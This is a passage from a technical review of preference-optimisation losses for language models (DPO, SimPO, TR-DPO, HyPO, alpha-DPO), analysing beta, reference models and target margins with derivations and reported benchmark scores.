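Zephyr and Tulu 2 were both trained with a β of 0.1. The best values here were lower, at 0.01 for mistral-7b and 0.02 for tulu-2-7b. At 0.01, tulu-2-7b scored lower than before training, and at 0.005 it no longer wrote usable text. A smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, also did best at 0.02, though its score rose only from 4.82 to 5.89.

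Reward accuracy barely depends on β, while likelihood accuracy rises sharply as β falls. The equation for G_opt predicts this, because the same reward difference changes the gap more when β is smaller. But likelihood accuracy is a poor guide to answer quality. The tulu-2-7b run that ended in degenerate text ranked 68% of pairs correctly by likelihood, compared with 54% for the best run.

Changes to individual tokens may explain why low values of β are risky. Liu and colleagues compared each token's log-probability before and after DPO. Most tokens changed little, but a small group changed a great deal, and the group grew as β fell. Among the common tokens, log-probability fell most for the end-of-sequence token, which ends an answer, so models trained with a smaller β wrote longer answers. A fall of 10 in log-probability makes a token about 22,000 times less probable, but the KL penalty applies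 to whole answers and does little to prevent such a large change in a few tokens.

### What removing the reference means in theory

Liu and colleagues also worked out what happens if a developer deletes the reference model from the DPO loss and puts nothing in its place:

L = −log σ( β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x) )

The derivation follows the same steps as DPO's, from a different objective. The policy now maximises the average of r(x, y) plus β · H(π), where H is the entropy, the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own answers. Entropy is high when a policy spreads its probability over many answers. The best policy is

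π_opt(y|x) = exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives β log π_opt(y|x) + β log Z(x), and Z(x) cancels between the two answers as before. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the maximum-entropy setting. DPO reduces to it when the reference model gives every text the same probability, because the reference terms then cancel.

In the three-answer example with β = 1, the best policy without a reference gives the answers probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The probabilities now follow the order of the rewards, as they always do without a reference. However, the objective contains no information about which texts are plausible language. Suppose the prompt also has 1,000 possible nonsense answers, each with a reward of −2. Each one is improbable, but together they take 92% of the probability. A reference model that gave all the nonsense a combined probability of 0.001 would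 keep the nonsense's share below 0.01%.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, connected this result to SimPO. They describe SimPO as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with length normalisation and the target margin γ added. Neither addition follows from the derivation, and they call both "post-hoc empirical modifications". Length normalisation also breaks a step of the derivation, because dividing β by each answer's length gives the two answers different multiples of log Z(x), which cancel only if the answers are equally long. The maximum-entropy reading therefore explains the objective behind SimPO's reference-free part, but SimPO's full loss still has no derivation like DPO's.

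Real training also stops far from the theoretical optimum. A SimPO policy starts as the SFT model and takes a limited number of small steps, so it inherits that model's knowledge of plausible language without any term in the loss to protect it. (Çağatan and Akgün found that this protection often failed when they trained online with an entropy bonus.)

### What removing the reference does in practice

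On mistral-7b, Liu and colleagues compared DPO with the bare reference-free loss, each at its best β. The model trained with the reference-free loss scored 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, against 16.25 for DPO, and its answers were about twice as long (745 tokens against 359). It ranked a larger share of held-out pairs correctly by likelihood (0.697 against 0.605). Training with the reference-free loss changed the probability of the end-of-sequence token more than DPO did, but the changes differed less between chosen and rejected answers.

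Its best β was 100. In the maximum-entropy objective, such a large value should push the policy towards writing random text. Its effect in the loss is more modest. Once the chosen answer's log-probability is 0.05 higher than the rejected answer's, the pair's gradient weight drops to 0.007. A pair therefore has almost no effect on training soon after the policy ranks it correctly, which probably limits the damage.

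Liu and colleagues tried a third loss, which compares the answer's probability given the prompt with the SFT model's probability for the same text without the prompt. This scored 13.63 with answers of 389 tokens, so most of the extra length disappeared even with this cruder reference. They also cite a score of 14.7 for ORPO, another reference-free method, in a comparable setting. ORPO had previously beaten Zephyr, a DPO model trained with β = 0.1, and DPO overtook ORPO only after tuning.

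These results are evidence against removing the reference model without a substitute, but SimPO includes a substitute. The bare loss scored close to the 11.9 that Meng and colleagues reported for SimPO without length normalisation on Mistral-Base, a model trained by the same recipe as mistral-7b. Full SimPO scored 21.5, well above Liu and colleagues' best DPO score, although the two groups trained and tuned their models separately.

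To measure how far SimPO moves from its starting model, Meng and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between the trained policy and the SFT model for several values of β on Mistral-Base. They describe SimPO's divergence as "reasonably small" and attribute this to a low learning rate, preference data that cover many kinds of task, and large models' general ability to learn new things without forgetting old ones. Raising β reduced the divergence under both losses, and more sharply under DPO. For SimPO, this fits the role of the ratio γ/β, since raising β with γ fixed lowers the target gap per token.

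Meng and colleagues calculated the divergence on chosen answers from a held-out set, while the KL divergence in the RLHF objective is an average over answers that the policy writes. Their measurement might therefore not detect a policy that begins to write something new but leaves the probabilities of the dataset's answers almost unchanged. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they accept that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate.

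On Mistral-Base, smaller values of β gave better AlpacaEval 2 scores even though the trained model diverged further from the reference model. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak reference model is not worthwhile.

### How large the reference margins are

If the reference model gave both answers in every pair nearly the same probability, γ_ref would be close to zero and dropping the reference would do little harm. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) makes this argument for on-policy data, where the same model wrote both answers. Çağatan and Akgün make a similar argument. They found that G_ref stayed within a narrow range while they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO. They suggest that in offline training the reference model mainly supplies a bounded margin, which a fixed number like SimPO's γ can roughly replace.

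Their plot shows batch averages, though, which hide most of the variation between pairs. The average of 64 independent pairs has only an eighth of the standard deviation of single pairs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, measured G_ref pair by pair for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on answers the model had written itself, and found a standard deviation of 46.7. With β = 0.1, the reference margin then has a standard deviation of 4.7, which is enough to determine the loss on many pairs. With β = 0.01 it is 0.47, and the reference model affects the loss on individual pairs much less.

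Even with on-policy data, the reference margin is not negligible at the common setting of β = 0.1. Much of the spread in this margin probably comes from differences in answer length. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, an answer that is 100 tokens longer than the other has a total log-probability about 50 lower.

### Using a stronger model as the reference

In DPO, the reference model can differ from the model that training starts from. Liu and colleagues kept the same starting models but used two stronger models as references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which score 20.55 and 34.40 on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows the best result over several values of β.

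| Model in training | Before DPO | Own SFT model as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-7b | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| tulu-2-7b | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

With the Mistral reference, mistral-7b gained 4 points and almost matched the reference model. With the same reference, tulu-2-7b ended below its starting score and produced degenerate text at three of the five values of β. Liu and colleagues infer that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the model in training. The mistral-7b model and the Mistral reference share a base model, and tulu-2-7b and Llama-3-70B both belong to the Llama family.

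The Mistral half of this explanation has better support than the Llama half. Tulu-2-7b gained only 0.7 points over using its own SFT model, and Llama 2 and Llama 3 split text into different tokens. The combination still worked, which shows that the two models do not need to share a vocabulary, because DPO only compares log-probabilities of whole answers. When mistral-7b used the Llama reference, its scores varied between 9.6 and 15.4 with no clear trend as β changed, so picking the best of five probably overstated the result. Four pairings are too few to establish what makes a reference compatible, and Liu and colleagues say the field needs tools to measure it.

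The best β also changed, from 0.01 or 0.02 to 1.0 in both successful pairings. The shape of the loss offers an explanation. Yang and colleagues show that as β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches

max( 0, G_ref − G_θ )

where G_θ is the policy's gap. With a large β, a pair pushes the policy until its gap reaches the reference model's, and then stops. If the reference is the policy's own starting point, the gap is already there and a large β teaches almost nothing. If the reference is a better model, the policy learns to reproduce that model's gaps. A stronger reference therefore turns DPO partly into a way of copying another model's judgements, and the developer wants a β large enough to copy them closely.

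An easier way to get a stronger reference is to use a model already trained with DPO. Liu and colleagues took their best DPO-trained mistral-7b, which scored 16.24, and used it as the reference for training the original mistral-7b again. The best run scored 16.75, again with β = 1.0, while the other four values of β gave 14.8 to 15.2. Only one run in five improved on the reference, and its half-point gain could easily be due to chance.

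A developer who is unsure which reference model to trust can use several. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes a loss that is a weighted average of the DPO losses against each reference model. The developer then has to choose the weights as well as the models.

### Updating the reference during training

Another option is to update the reference model during training so that it follows the policy. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) proposed this as TR-DPO, where TR stands for trust region, and tested two schemes. A soft update moves the reference model's parameters a fraction α of the way towards the policy's after every training step. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps.

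A hard update sets every implicit reward back to zero. Each pair's loss returns to 0.69 and its gradient weight to 0.5, so pairs that the policy had already learned begin to push again. Suppose that training reached the best policy before each update. The first round would give the SFT model reweighted by exp(r/β), the second would multiply that by exp(r/β) again, and after k rounds the policy would be

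π_k(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) · exp( k · r(x, y)/β )

This is the target policy of ordinary DPO with β divided by k. In theory, then, updating the reference has the same effect as gradually lowering β, and any further benefit must come from the path that training takes.

Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the path training takes affects the result. The DPO loss flattens as reward differences grow. DPO often lowers the log-probabilities of both answers, and they suspect that a flat loss makes this decline hard to reverse, so probability moves to texts outside the dataset. Resetting the reference makes the loss steep again. In a toy problem, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the training data, and the versions that updated the reference moved less.

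*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* varies β to test whether a lower β alone could explain the gains of TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training. For Pythia 2.8B on a dialogue dataset, it plots GPT-4's ratings of the answers against the policy's KL divergence from the original SFT model. At low divergence, DPO and TR-DPO did about equally well. At high divergence, DPO's ratings fell, while TR-DPO's held up better and reached a higher peak. Lowering β alone did not match TR-DPO's results, but the ratings cover only 150 prompts, all chosen for provocative content.

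The gains on chat benchmarks look large. These are the results with α = 0.8 and τ = 32:

| Model | Benchmark | DPO | Soft update | Hard update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3-Base | Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 21.3 | 20.2 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 32.6 | 34.7 | 32.4 |

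However, the DPO column comes from the SimPO paper, where the set-up was different. Gorbatovski and colleagues' Llama-3-Base model scored 8.5 before preference training, compared with 6.2 in the SimPO paper. For Llama-3-Instruct, they picked the best and worst of eight answers per prompt, compared with five in the SimPO paper. A 2-point head start can't easily explain the 9-point difference on the Base model, but the different set-up could explain the 2- to 3-point differences on the Instruct model.

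The results are less one-sided where the researchers trained both methods themselves. They trained Pythia models on dialogue and summarisation, and GPT-4 compared 500 answers from each TR-DPO model with DPO's. At 2.8 billion parameters, the size they had used to choose α and τ, TR-DPO won more often than it lost in all four comparisons. At 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, it won more often in four comparisons and lost more often in the other four. With 500 answers, a gap between wins and losses of less than about 8 percentage points could be chance, and most of the gaps were smaller than that.

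*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for the TRL library that combines the two schemes by making a partial update every fixed number of steps. It explains the benefit differently, saying that with a fixed reference, the KL penalty grows as the policy improves until it dominates the loss. However, the DPO loss has no separate KL penalty. Instead, the gradient weight shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference. Updating the reference also means that a developer can no longer calculate its log-probabilities once and store them.

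### When the reference ranks the pair wrongly

The equation for G_opt has an awkward consequence, which Yang and colleagues make the centre of their paper. The best policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one only if

G_ref > −( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β

If the reference model favours the rejected answer too strongly, the best policy under the RLHF objective also favours it. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO's derivation implicitly assumes this never happens, and that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when that assumption holds for every pair.

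In this example, a pair has a true reward difference of 1, so 73% of judges prefer the chosen answer, and its reference gap is −30. With β = 0.1, the condition requires a reference gap above −10, so this pair fails it. The table shows values for the pair as the policy's gap rises.

| Policy's gap | Reward difference (β = 0.1) | Loss (β = 0.1) | Gradient weight (β = 0.1) | Gradient weight (β = 0.01) |
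|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 (start) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −20 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| −10 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

With β = 0.1, the loss has fallen by more than 80% when the gap reaches −10, although the policy still makes the rejected answer e^10 times as probable as the chosen one. Yang and colleagues call the region between the reference gap and zero the undesirable solution space, where a policy has improved on the reference model but still ranks the pair wrongly. The gradient always pushes the gap towards zero, but it weakens along the way, so training may end before the policy ranks the pair correctly. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the same effect premature satisfaction. In their example, with β = 1, a policy whose gap has moved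 from −3 to −1 has a gradient weight of only 0.12.

The weakening gradient is real, but the claim about equivalence does not hold up as stated. Suppose that many judges compare the two answers, and that a share p of them prefers y_w, where p is σ of the true reward difference. The pair then appears in the data in both orders, and the average DPO loss is

−p · log σ(z) − (1 − p) · log σ(−z)

where z = β(G_θ − G_ref). This is lowest when σ(z) = p, so z equals the true reward difference and G_θ equals G_opt. In the example, that is a gap of −20. With ideal data DPO and the RLHF objective therefore have the same optimum, whether or not Yang and colleagues' condition holds. When it fails, the shared optimum itself prefers the rejected answer.

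In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the algebra behind the DPO loss holds in every case. They argue that DPO diverges from RLHF because it always pushes the gap upwards, so its optimal gap is infinite, while RLHF's is finite. This is true if each pair appears once, with a single label, as in most real datasets, but it is then equally true of pairs that meet the condition. With one label per pair, DPO therefore differs from RLHF on every pair, however good the reference model is.

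The problem described by the condition comes from the objective that DPO and RLHF share. Both weigh the reference model's information against the reward, and if that information is bad enough, the result is bad. Real data adds a second problem, in optimisation. The loss would eventually push the policy's gap past zero, but the gradient weights become so small that the gap may not get there in a normal training run. Lowering β helps with both problems. With β = 0.01, the optimum in the example is a gap of +70, and the gradient weight at zero is still 0.43. This agrees with the sweep by Liu and colleagues, in which likelihood accuracy on mistral-7b rose from 0.495 to 0.605 as β fell from 0.1 to 0.01.

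### How often this happens, and whether it matters

Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs failed their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. Yuan and colleagues counted the UltraFeedback pairs with a negative reference gap and found fewer with stronger reference models, but the share was still about 45% for a model already trained with SimPO.

The first figure depends on the scale of the rewards. Yang and colleagues report that the reward difference divided by β averages 0.20, so the reward difference averages 0.02. On the Bradley-Terry scale, judges would then prefer the chosen answer only 50.5% of the time. That seems too low for a comparison between the best and worst of five answers, so the rewards were probably on some other scale. If the true differences were around 2, which corresponds to 88% agreement, and the reference gaps are roughly normally distributed, about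 30% of pairs would fail the condition.

Both figures also use whole-answer log-probabilities, which depend heavily on length. In the worked pair from the comparison of the two losses, the reference gap is −108, mostly because the chosen answer is twice as long. To close that gap without changing the rejected answer's log-probability, the policy would have to raise the chosen answer's average from −0.95 to −0.41 per token. A policy can write good long answers without doing that. SimPO trains a model to rank answers by their average log-probability, so the SimPO-trained reference can easily rank them differently by the total.

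A negative gap is therefore weak evidence that the reference model misjudges a pair. The evidence is stronger when the two answers have similar lengths, but neither count separates out those pairs.

To test the effect of a bad reference directly, Yang and colleagues created one by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset. They then ran preference training on the remaining pairs, comparing DPO with their own loss, Constrained Preference Optimization. Their loss is unrelated to Contrastive Preference Optimization, a 2024 method with the same initials. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4.1.

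| Share of data used to corrupt the model | Pairs failing the condition | DPO | Constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.23 | 27.60 |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.48 | 27.35 |
| 40% | 60.0% | 15.98 | 24.34 |

The constrained loss did far better each time. Yang and colleagues also report that many more training pairs stayed in the undesirable region under DPO. But the corrupted model was both the reference and the starting point, so the test does not show how much of DPO's poor result came from the reference. Training the corrupted model against a clean reference would have separated the two effects. The comparison also lacks a DPO score for the uncorrupted model under the same judge. The constrained loss scored 33.97 without corruption, so corruption hurt it too.

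### Repairing the margin

Yuan and colleagues propose a smaller repair, HyPO, which replaces G_ref with max(0, G_ref) in the DPO loss. This changes the loss only for pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. For those pairs, the loss leaves out the reference term and keeps training the model until the chosen answer is clearly more likely than the rejected one. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, across base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and Llama 3. The loss is no longer tied to the RLHF objective, or to the reference model's estimate of which text is plausible, for the pairs it changes.

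*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty to the unchanged DPO loss. The penalty is active only while the policy gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. It pushes the policy away from a third answer, the one the reference model produces by picking the most probable token at every step.

The constrained loss of Yang and colleagues starts from a different objective. They add a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for a larger gap on the training pairs, with a weight that they also call γ. Deriving a loss from this, with an approximation, gives

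L = −log σ( β(G_θ − G_ref) − γ · ( 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The extra term is a positive margin that is larger when both answers have low probability under the reference model. The formula is unusable if taken literally. A 100-token answer with a log-probability of −82 has a reciprocal probability of about 4 × 10^35, so no policy could meet the margin. The results suggest that the actual margin was smaller, since values of γ from 0.2 to 0.4 all gave win rates between 31 and 34. The training code may have used average probabilities per token. For the worked pair, with the paper's setting of γ = 0.25, that would make the margin about 1.2, close to SimPO's target margins.

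In the main comparison, which used the uncorrupted model and the original GPT-4 Turbo judge, the constrained loss scored 26.57 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 25.09, with SimPO in between. The constrained loss led DPO by more on Arena-Hard, 32.6 to 28.9.

Yang and colleagues also tested HyPO's clipping of G_ref. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the clipped version scored 23.86 and the constrained loss scored 33.97. This does not contradict Yuan and colleagues, who compared clipping with ordinary DPO, because Yang and colleagues give no DPO score under that judge. Yang and colleagues had identified negative reference margins as the fault in DPO. Clipping removes all of these margins, yet the constrained loss still scored 10 points higher, so most of its advantage must come from the positive margin it adds to every pair, including those the reference model already ranks correctly.

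## What the target margin does

Like the constrained loss, SimPO adds a positive margin to every pair. SimPO's margin is a fixed number, γ. Meng and colleagues took the idea from classification, where a wider gap between two classes typically improves a model's performance on new data. That finding concerns models that start from random parameters, whereas preference training starts from a model that already writes well.

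### A soft target

The SimPO loss is −log σ(Δ − γ), where Δ is the reward difference and γ is the target margin. When Δ reaches γ, the loss is 0.69 and the gradient weight σ(γ − Δ) is 0.5, so the pair still affects the policy. The weight shrinks as Δ grows further but never reaches zero. A hinge loss, max(0, γ − Δ), would stop at the target, and the IPO loss penalises a pair for overshooting.

What γ changes is how strongly each pair pushes:

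| Reward difference Δ | Gradient weight, γ = 0 | Gradient weight, γ = 1.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.076 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.011 | 4.4 |

For a well-separated pair, σ(γ − Δ) is close to e^(γ − Δ), so the margin multiplies the weight by about e^γ, or 4.5 when γ = 1.5. A pair that the policy strongly misranks already has a weight near 1, so the margin adds almost nothing. The margin therefore evens out the weights. A pair at Δ = −4 has 55 times the weight of a pair at Δ = 4 without the margin, and 13 times with it.

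If γ is very large, the loss is almost the straight line γ − Δ over the relevant range of Δ. The gradient with respect to Δ is then close to its maximum size for every pair, including pairs that the policy learned long ago and pairs with a wrong label.

### How the margin distorts confidence

A short derivation shows that a target margin makes a policy overstate σ(Δ), the Bradley-Terry probability that one answer beats the other.

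Suppose that a share p of annotators prefers answer A to answer B, and that the dataset contains the pair in both orders in those proportions. Let Δ be A's reward minus B's. The average loss is

−p · log σ(Δ − γ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ − γ)

Setting its derivative to zero gives

p · σ(γ − Δ) = (1 − p) · σ(γ + Δ)

The left side is the push from annotators who chose A, and the right side is the push from those who chose B. With γ = 0 the two balance when σ(Δ) = p, so the policy's confidence matches the annotators' agreement. For any γ, with k = p/(1 − p), the solution is

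e^Δ = ( k − 1 + √( (k − 1)² + 4k · e^(−2γ) ) ) / ( 2e^(−γ) )

| Share preferring A | Best Δ, γ = 0 | Best Δ, γ = 1.5 | Confidence σ(Δ), γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.02 | 0.74 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.85 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 3.59 | 0.97 |

These values follow from the formula and are not experimental results. When annotators are evenly split, the best reward difference stays at zero because the pushes toward the two responses remain equal. With γ = 1.5, a 70% preference for A makes the policy as confident as an 86% preference would without the margin. The margin increases the best reward difference proportionally most for weak majorities, multiplying it by about 2.7 near a tie. For strong preferences, it adds an amount that approaches γ.

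Meng and colleagues note that Bradley-Terry models of sport have a term for home advantage that is similar to the target margin, γ. But the home team is known before the match, whereas an answer is "chosen" only because it won. As a result, SimPO's probabilities for the two outcomes do not sum to one. If two answers have equal rewards and γ = 1.5, each has a probability of 0.18 of beating the other, and the remaining 0.64 is assigned to neither outcome.

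If each pair appears only once, with one label, the reward difference that minimizes the loss is infinite for every γ, as it is for DPO, and the margin affects only how far the policy moves in a finite training run. But datasets contain many similar pairs with conflicting labels, and a model cannot fit each one separately, so something like this distortion probably occurs in practice.

Overconfidence does not necessarily lower a benchmark score. With β = 2, raising Δ from 0.85 to 1.85 makes the typical token of the preferred answer 2.5 times as probable as that of the other answer, instead of 1.5 times. If a judge compares the model's answers with a baseline's, a policy that nearly always writes what the majority likes can beat one that reproduces the annotators' disagreement.

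### Tests of γ in SimPO

Meng and colleagues trained SimPO with γ = 0 on two models and compared the results with their tuned versions:

| Model | Tuned γ | AlpacaEval 2, tuned γ | AlpacaEval 2, γ = 0 | Arena-Hard, tuned γ | Arena-Hard, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 1.6 | 21.5 | 16.8 | 16.6 | 11.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.3 | 32.1 | 30.9 | 21.0 | 20.5 |

Removing γ lowered Mistral-Base's AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.7 points, which is well beyond the benchmark's noise, and Mistral-Instruct's by 1.2 points, which could be chance. The larger drop for Mistral-Base is not surprising, since its margin had been five times as large. Without γ, SimPO still scored above DPO on both models, but its lead shrank by about three quarters on Mistral-Base and about a quarter on Mistral-Instruct.

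The SimPO paper varied the target margin γ on Mistral-Base. Reward accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising with γ, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell. As γ increased, the reward differences also spread out and the average log-probability of the chosen answers dropped. Like DPO's loss, SimPO's depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so a policy can meet a large margin by making both answers less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further.

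Meng and colleagues suggest a trade-off between learning the true rewards and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated, which they leave for later work. The derivation above fits their suggestion that calibration can suffer. It also shows that reward accuracy cannot detect this problem, because it depends only on the sign of Δ, which stays the same when the model overstates a majority.

### Choosing a value

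Meng and colleagues recommend a γ between 0.5 and 1.5 when β is between 2.0 and 2.5, although two of their four tuned values, 0.3 and 1.6, are outside that range.

Both of those settings are also at the edge of the range searched, so the best γ for either model may be outside it. Of the values tried (0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6), Mistral-Instruct did best at the lowest and Mistral-Base at the highest. The search covered twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO and three values of β for DPO. Meng and colleagues list the need to tune γ by hand as a limitation of SimPO.

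The ratio γ/β gives the target gap per token, but two settings with the same ratio can behave differently. The distortion of confidence depends on γ alone, so raising β while keeping the ratio fixed increases it. For example, the ratio is 0.3 both with β = 2 and γ = 0.6 and with β = 10 and γ = 3, the values for the later version of Llama-3-Instruct. A 70% majority leads to a confidence of 0.76 in the first case and 0.96 in the second. The optimal gap per token is smaller in the second case, 0.33 compared with 0.58, because the larger β makes the loss steeper.

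### Adding a fixed margin to DPO

Meng and colleagues also tested whether a target margin helps DPO, using the loss −log σ(DPO's reward difference − γ). On Mistral-Base, the scores were nearly the same with the margin as without it (15.2 against 15.1 on AlpacaEval 2, and 10.3 against 10.4 on Arena-Hard). On Mistral-Instruct, they were lower with the margin (23.0 against 26.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and 14.7 against 16.3 on Arena-Hard).

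Their explanation is that DPO already has a margin for each pair, the reference margin γ_ref, so it doesn't need a second one. This is only partly convincing. Yuan and colleagues found that the reference model ranks nearly half of UltraFeedback pairs wrongly. For these pairs, DPO's built-in margin is negative and lowers the target, whereas γ raises it. Redundancy also doesn't explain a loss of 3.8 points on Mistral-Instruct.

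The gradient weights may also explain the lack of a gain. When DPO starts, every reward difference is zero, so γ = 1 raises every weight from 0.50 to 0.73. The Adam optimiser largely cancels such a uniform increase. In SimPO, pairs start with unequal reward differences, so γ changes their relative weights from the first step.

A separate test supports the same conclusion. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with six random seeds. Adding a fixed margin of 1 to DPO left its accuracy on test pairs unchanged at 71.2% and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 unchanged at 11.7. A reward model scored the answers from the version with the margin higher only 54.9% of the time.

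### Rescaling the reference margin

DPO's own margin has a fixed size relative to the rest of the loss, because β multiplies both the policy's log-probabilities and the reference model's. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, a blog post from about the time SimPO appeared, argues for separating the two. The loss becomes

−log σ( β · G_θ − κ · G_ref )

where G_θ and G_ref are again the policy's and the reference model's log-probability gaps between the chosen and rejected answers. (Cho writes γ for the scale κ, but it is a multiplier and has nothing to do with SimPO's target margin.) DPO is the case κ = β.

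Cho argues that DPO should learn about the same thing from a reference model and a sharper version of it, since what matters is which answer ranks higher. For example, squaring all of a reference model's probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one preserves the ranking of every pair of answers but doubles the log-probability gaps between them. A gap of 30 becomes 60, and with β = 0.1 the reference margin goes from 3 to 6. Halving κ would restore the original margins, but ordinary DPO has no way to do that.

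This premise conflicts with DPO's derivation. The RLHF objective depends on the reference model's probabilities as well as its rankings, and a sharper reference model encodes a stronger assumption about which texts are plausible. A developer who accepts that objective has no reason to undo the sharpening, but doubt that the SFT model's probabilities are that reliable is a good reason to treat κ as a setting.

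To see which pairs drive learning, Cho replaces the logistic loss with a hinge, max(0, κ · G_ref − β · G_θ). At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the two gaps are the same, and the outcome depends on κ:

| Scale of the reference margin | Pairs the reference ranks correctly | Pairs the reference ranks wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 | no learning | learning |
| κ = β (DPO) | no learning | no learning |
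| κ much larger than β | learning | no learning |

With a large κ, training continues to update the policy on pairs it already ranks correctly. Cho calls this a strange way to keep a policy near its starting point, and suspects that DPO's success comes more from luck, tuning and randomness than from its theory.

The middle row overstates the case against DPO. The original logistic loss starts at 0.69, with a weight of 0.5 on every pair, whereas Cho writes that it would also start close to zero. It therefore trains the policy from the first step, and it treats pairs alike whether the reference ranks them correctly or wrongly. The hinge analysis still shows which way κ shifts the emphasis. As Cho notes at the end of the post, SimPO in effect sets κ to zero and adds a constant margin.

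### α-DPO: more margin where the policy has moved most

A single γ asks for the same gap between a superb answer and a terrible one as between two nearly equal answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *α-DPO*, keep SimPO's length-normalised score but give each pair its own margin:

margin = γ + α · M*

M* is DPO's reward difference for the pair, minus the average over the dataset, divided by the standard deviation. α sets how much the margins vary, and α = 0 gives SimPO. With γ = 1 and α = 0.2, a pair whose reward difference is two standard deviations above the average has a margin of 1.4, and one two standard deviations below has a margin of 0.6. If the two responses in each pair have equal SimPO scores, the pairs' gradient weights are 0.80 and 0.65.

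So the loss sets a larger target margin for pairs on which the policy has already moved furthest in the right direction from the reference model. The gradient calculation treats the margin as a constant, because otherwise the policy could reduce the loss by lowering its own target. When Wu and colleagues removed this safeguard, the score of one Llama-3 model fell from 58.7 to 2.7.

They trained all three losses on four instruction-tuned models and report these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

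| Model | DPO | SimPO | α-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, later version | 51.9 | 55.6 | 58.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 20.3 | 30.2 | 32.3 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.4 |

α-DPO's gains over SimPO range from 1.0 to 3.1 points and average 2.3, although Wu and colleagues put the average gain over the best baseline at 3 points. On Arena-Hard, α-DPO gained between 0.7 and 3.0 points over SimPO.

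Their tests of other rules make it less certain that the improvement comes from the per-pair information. One variant raises the margin when the reference model favours the chosen answer, in effect adding a little of DPO's reference margin to SimPO. Another does the reverse. On the later Llama-3 model, both scored 56.3, slightly above SimPO's 55.6. Two rules that move every margin in opposite directions should not both help for the reasons given, so part of the improvement may come from extra tuning or chance. On Mistral-Instruct, the direction mattered. Adding the reference margin lowered the score to 28.6, while reversing it gave 32.2, almost the same as α-DPO. This weakly supports the view that DPO's reference margin can do harm, and suggests that the best κ in Cho's loss for Mistral would be near zero or even negative.

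The fixed part of the margin also remains important. Setting γ to zero in α-DPO lowered the score by 7.5 points on the later Llama-3 model, more than the 3.1-point difference between α-DPO and SimPO, but by only 0.4 points on Mistral-Instruct. The published γ values for α-DPO, from 0.15 to 0.6, may be γ/β ratios, which the SimPO training script takes as input. With β = 10, a literal γ of 0.4 would set a target gap of only 0.04 per token, and removing such a small target seems unlikely to lower the score by 7.5 points.

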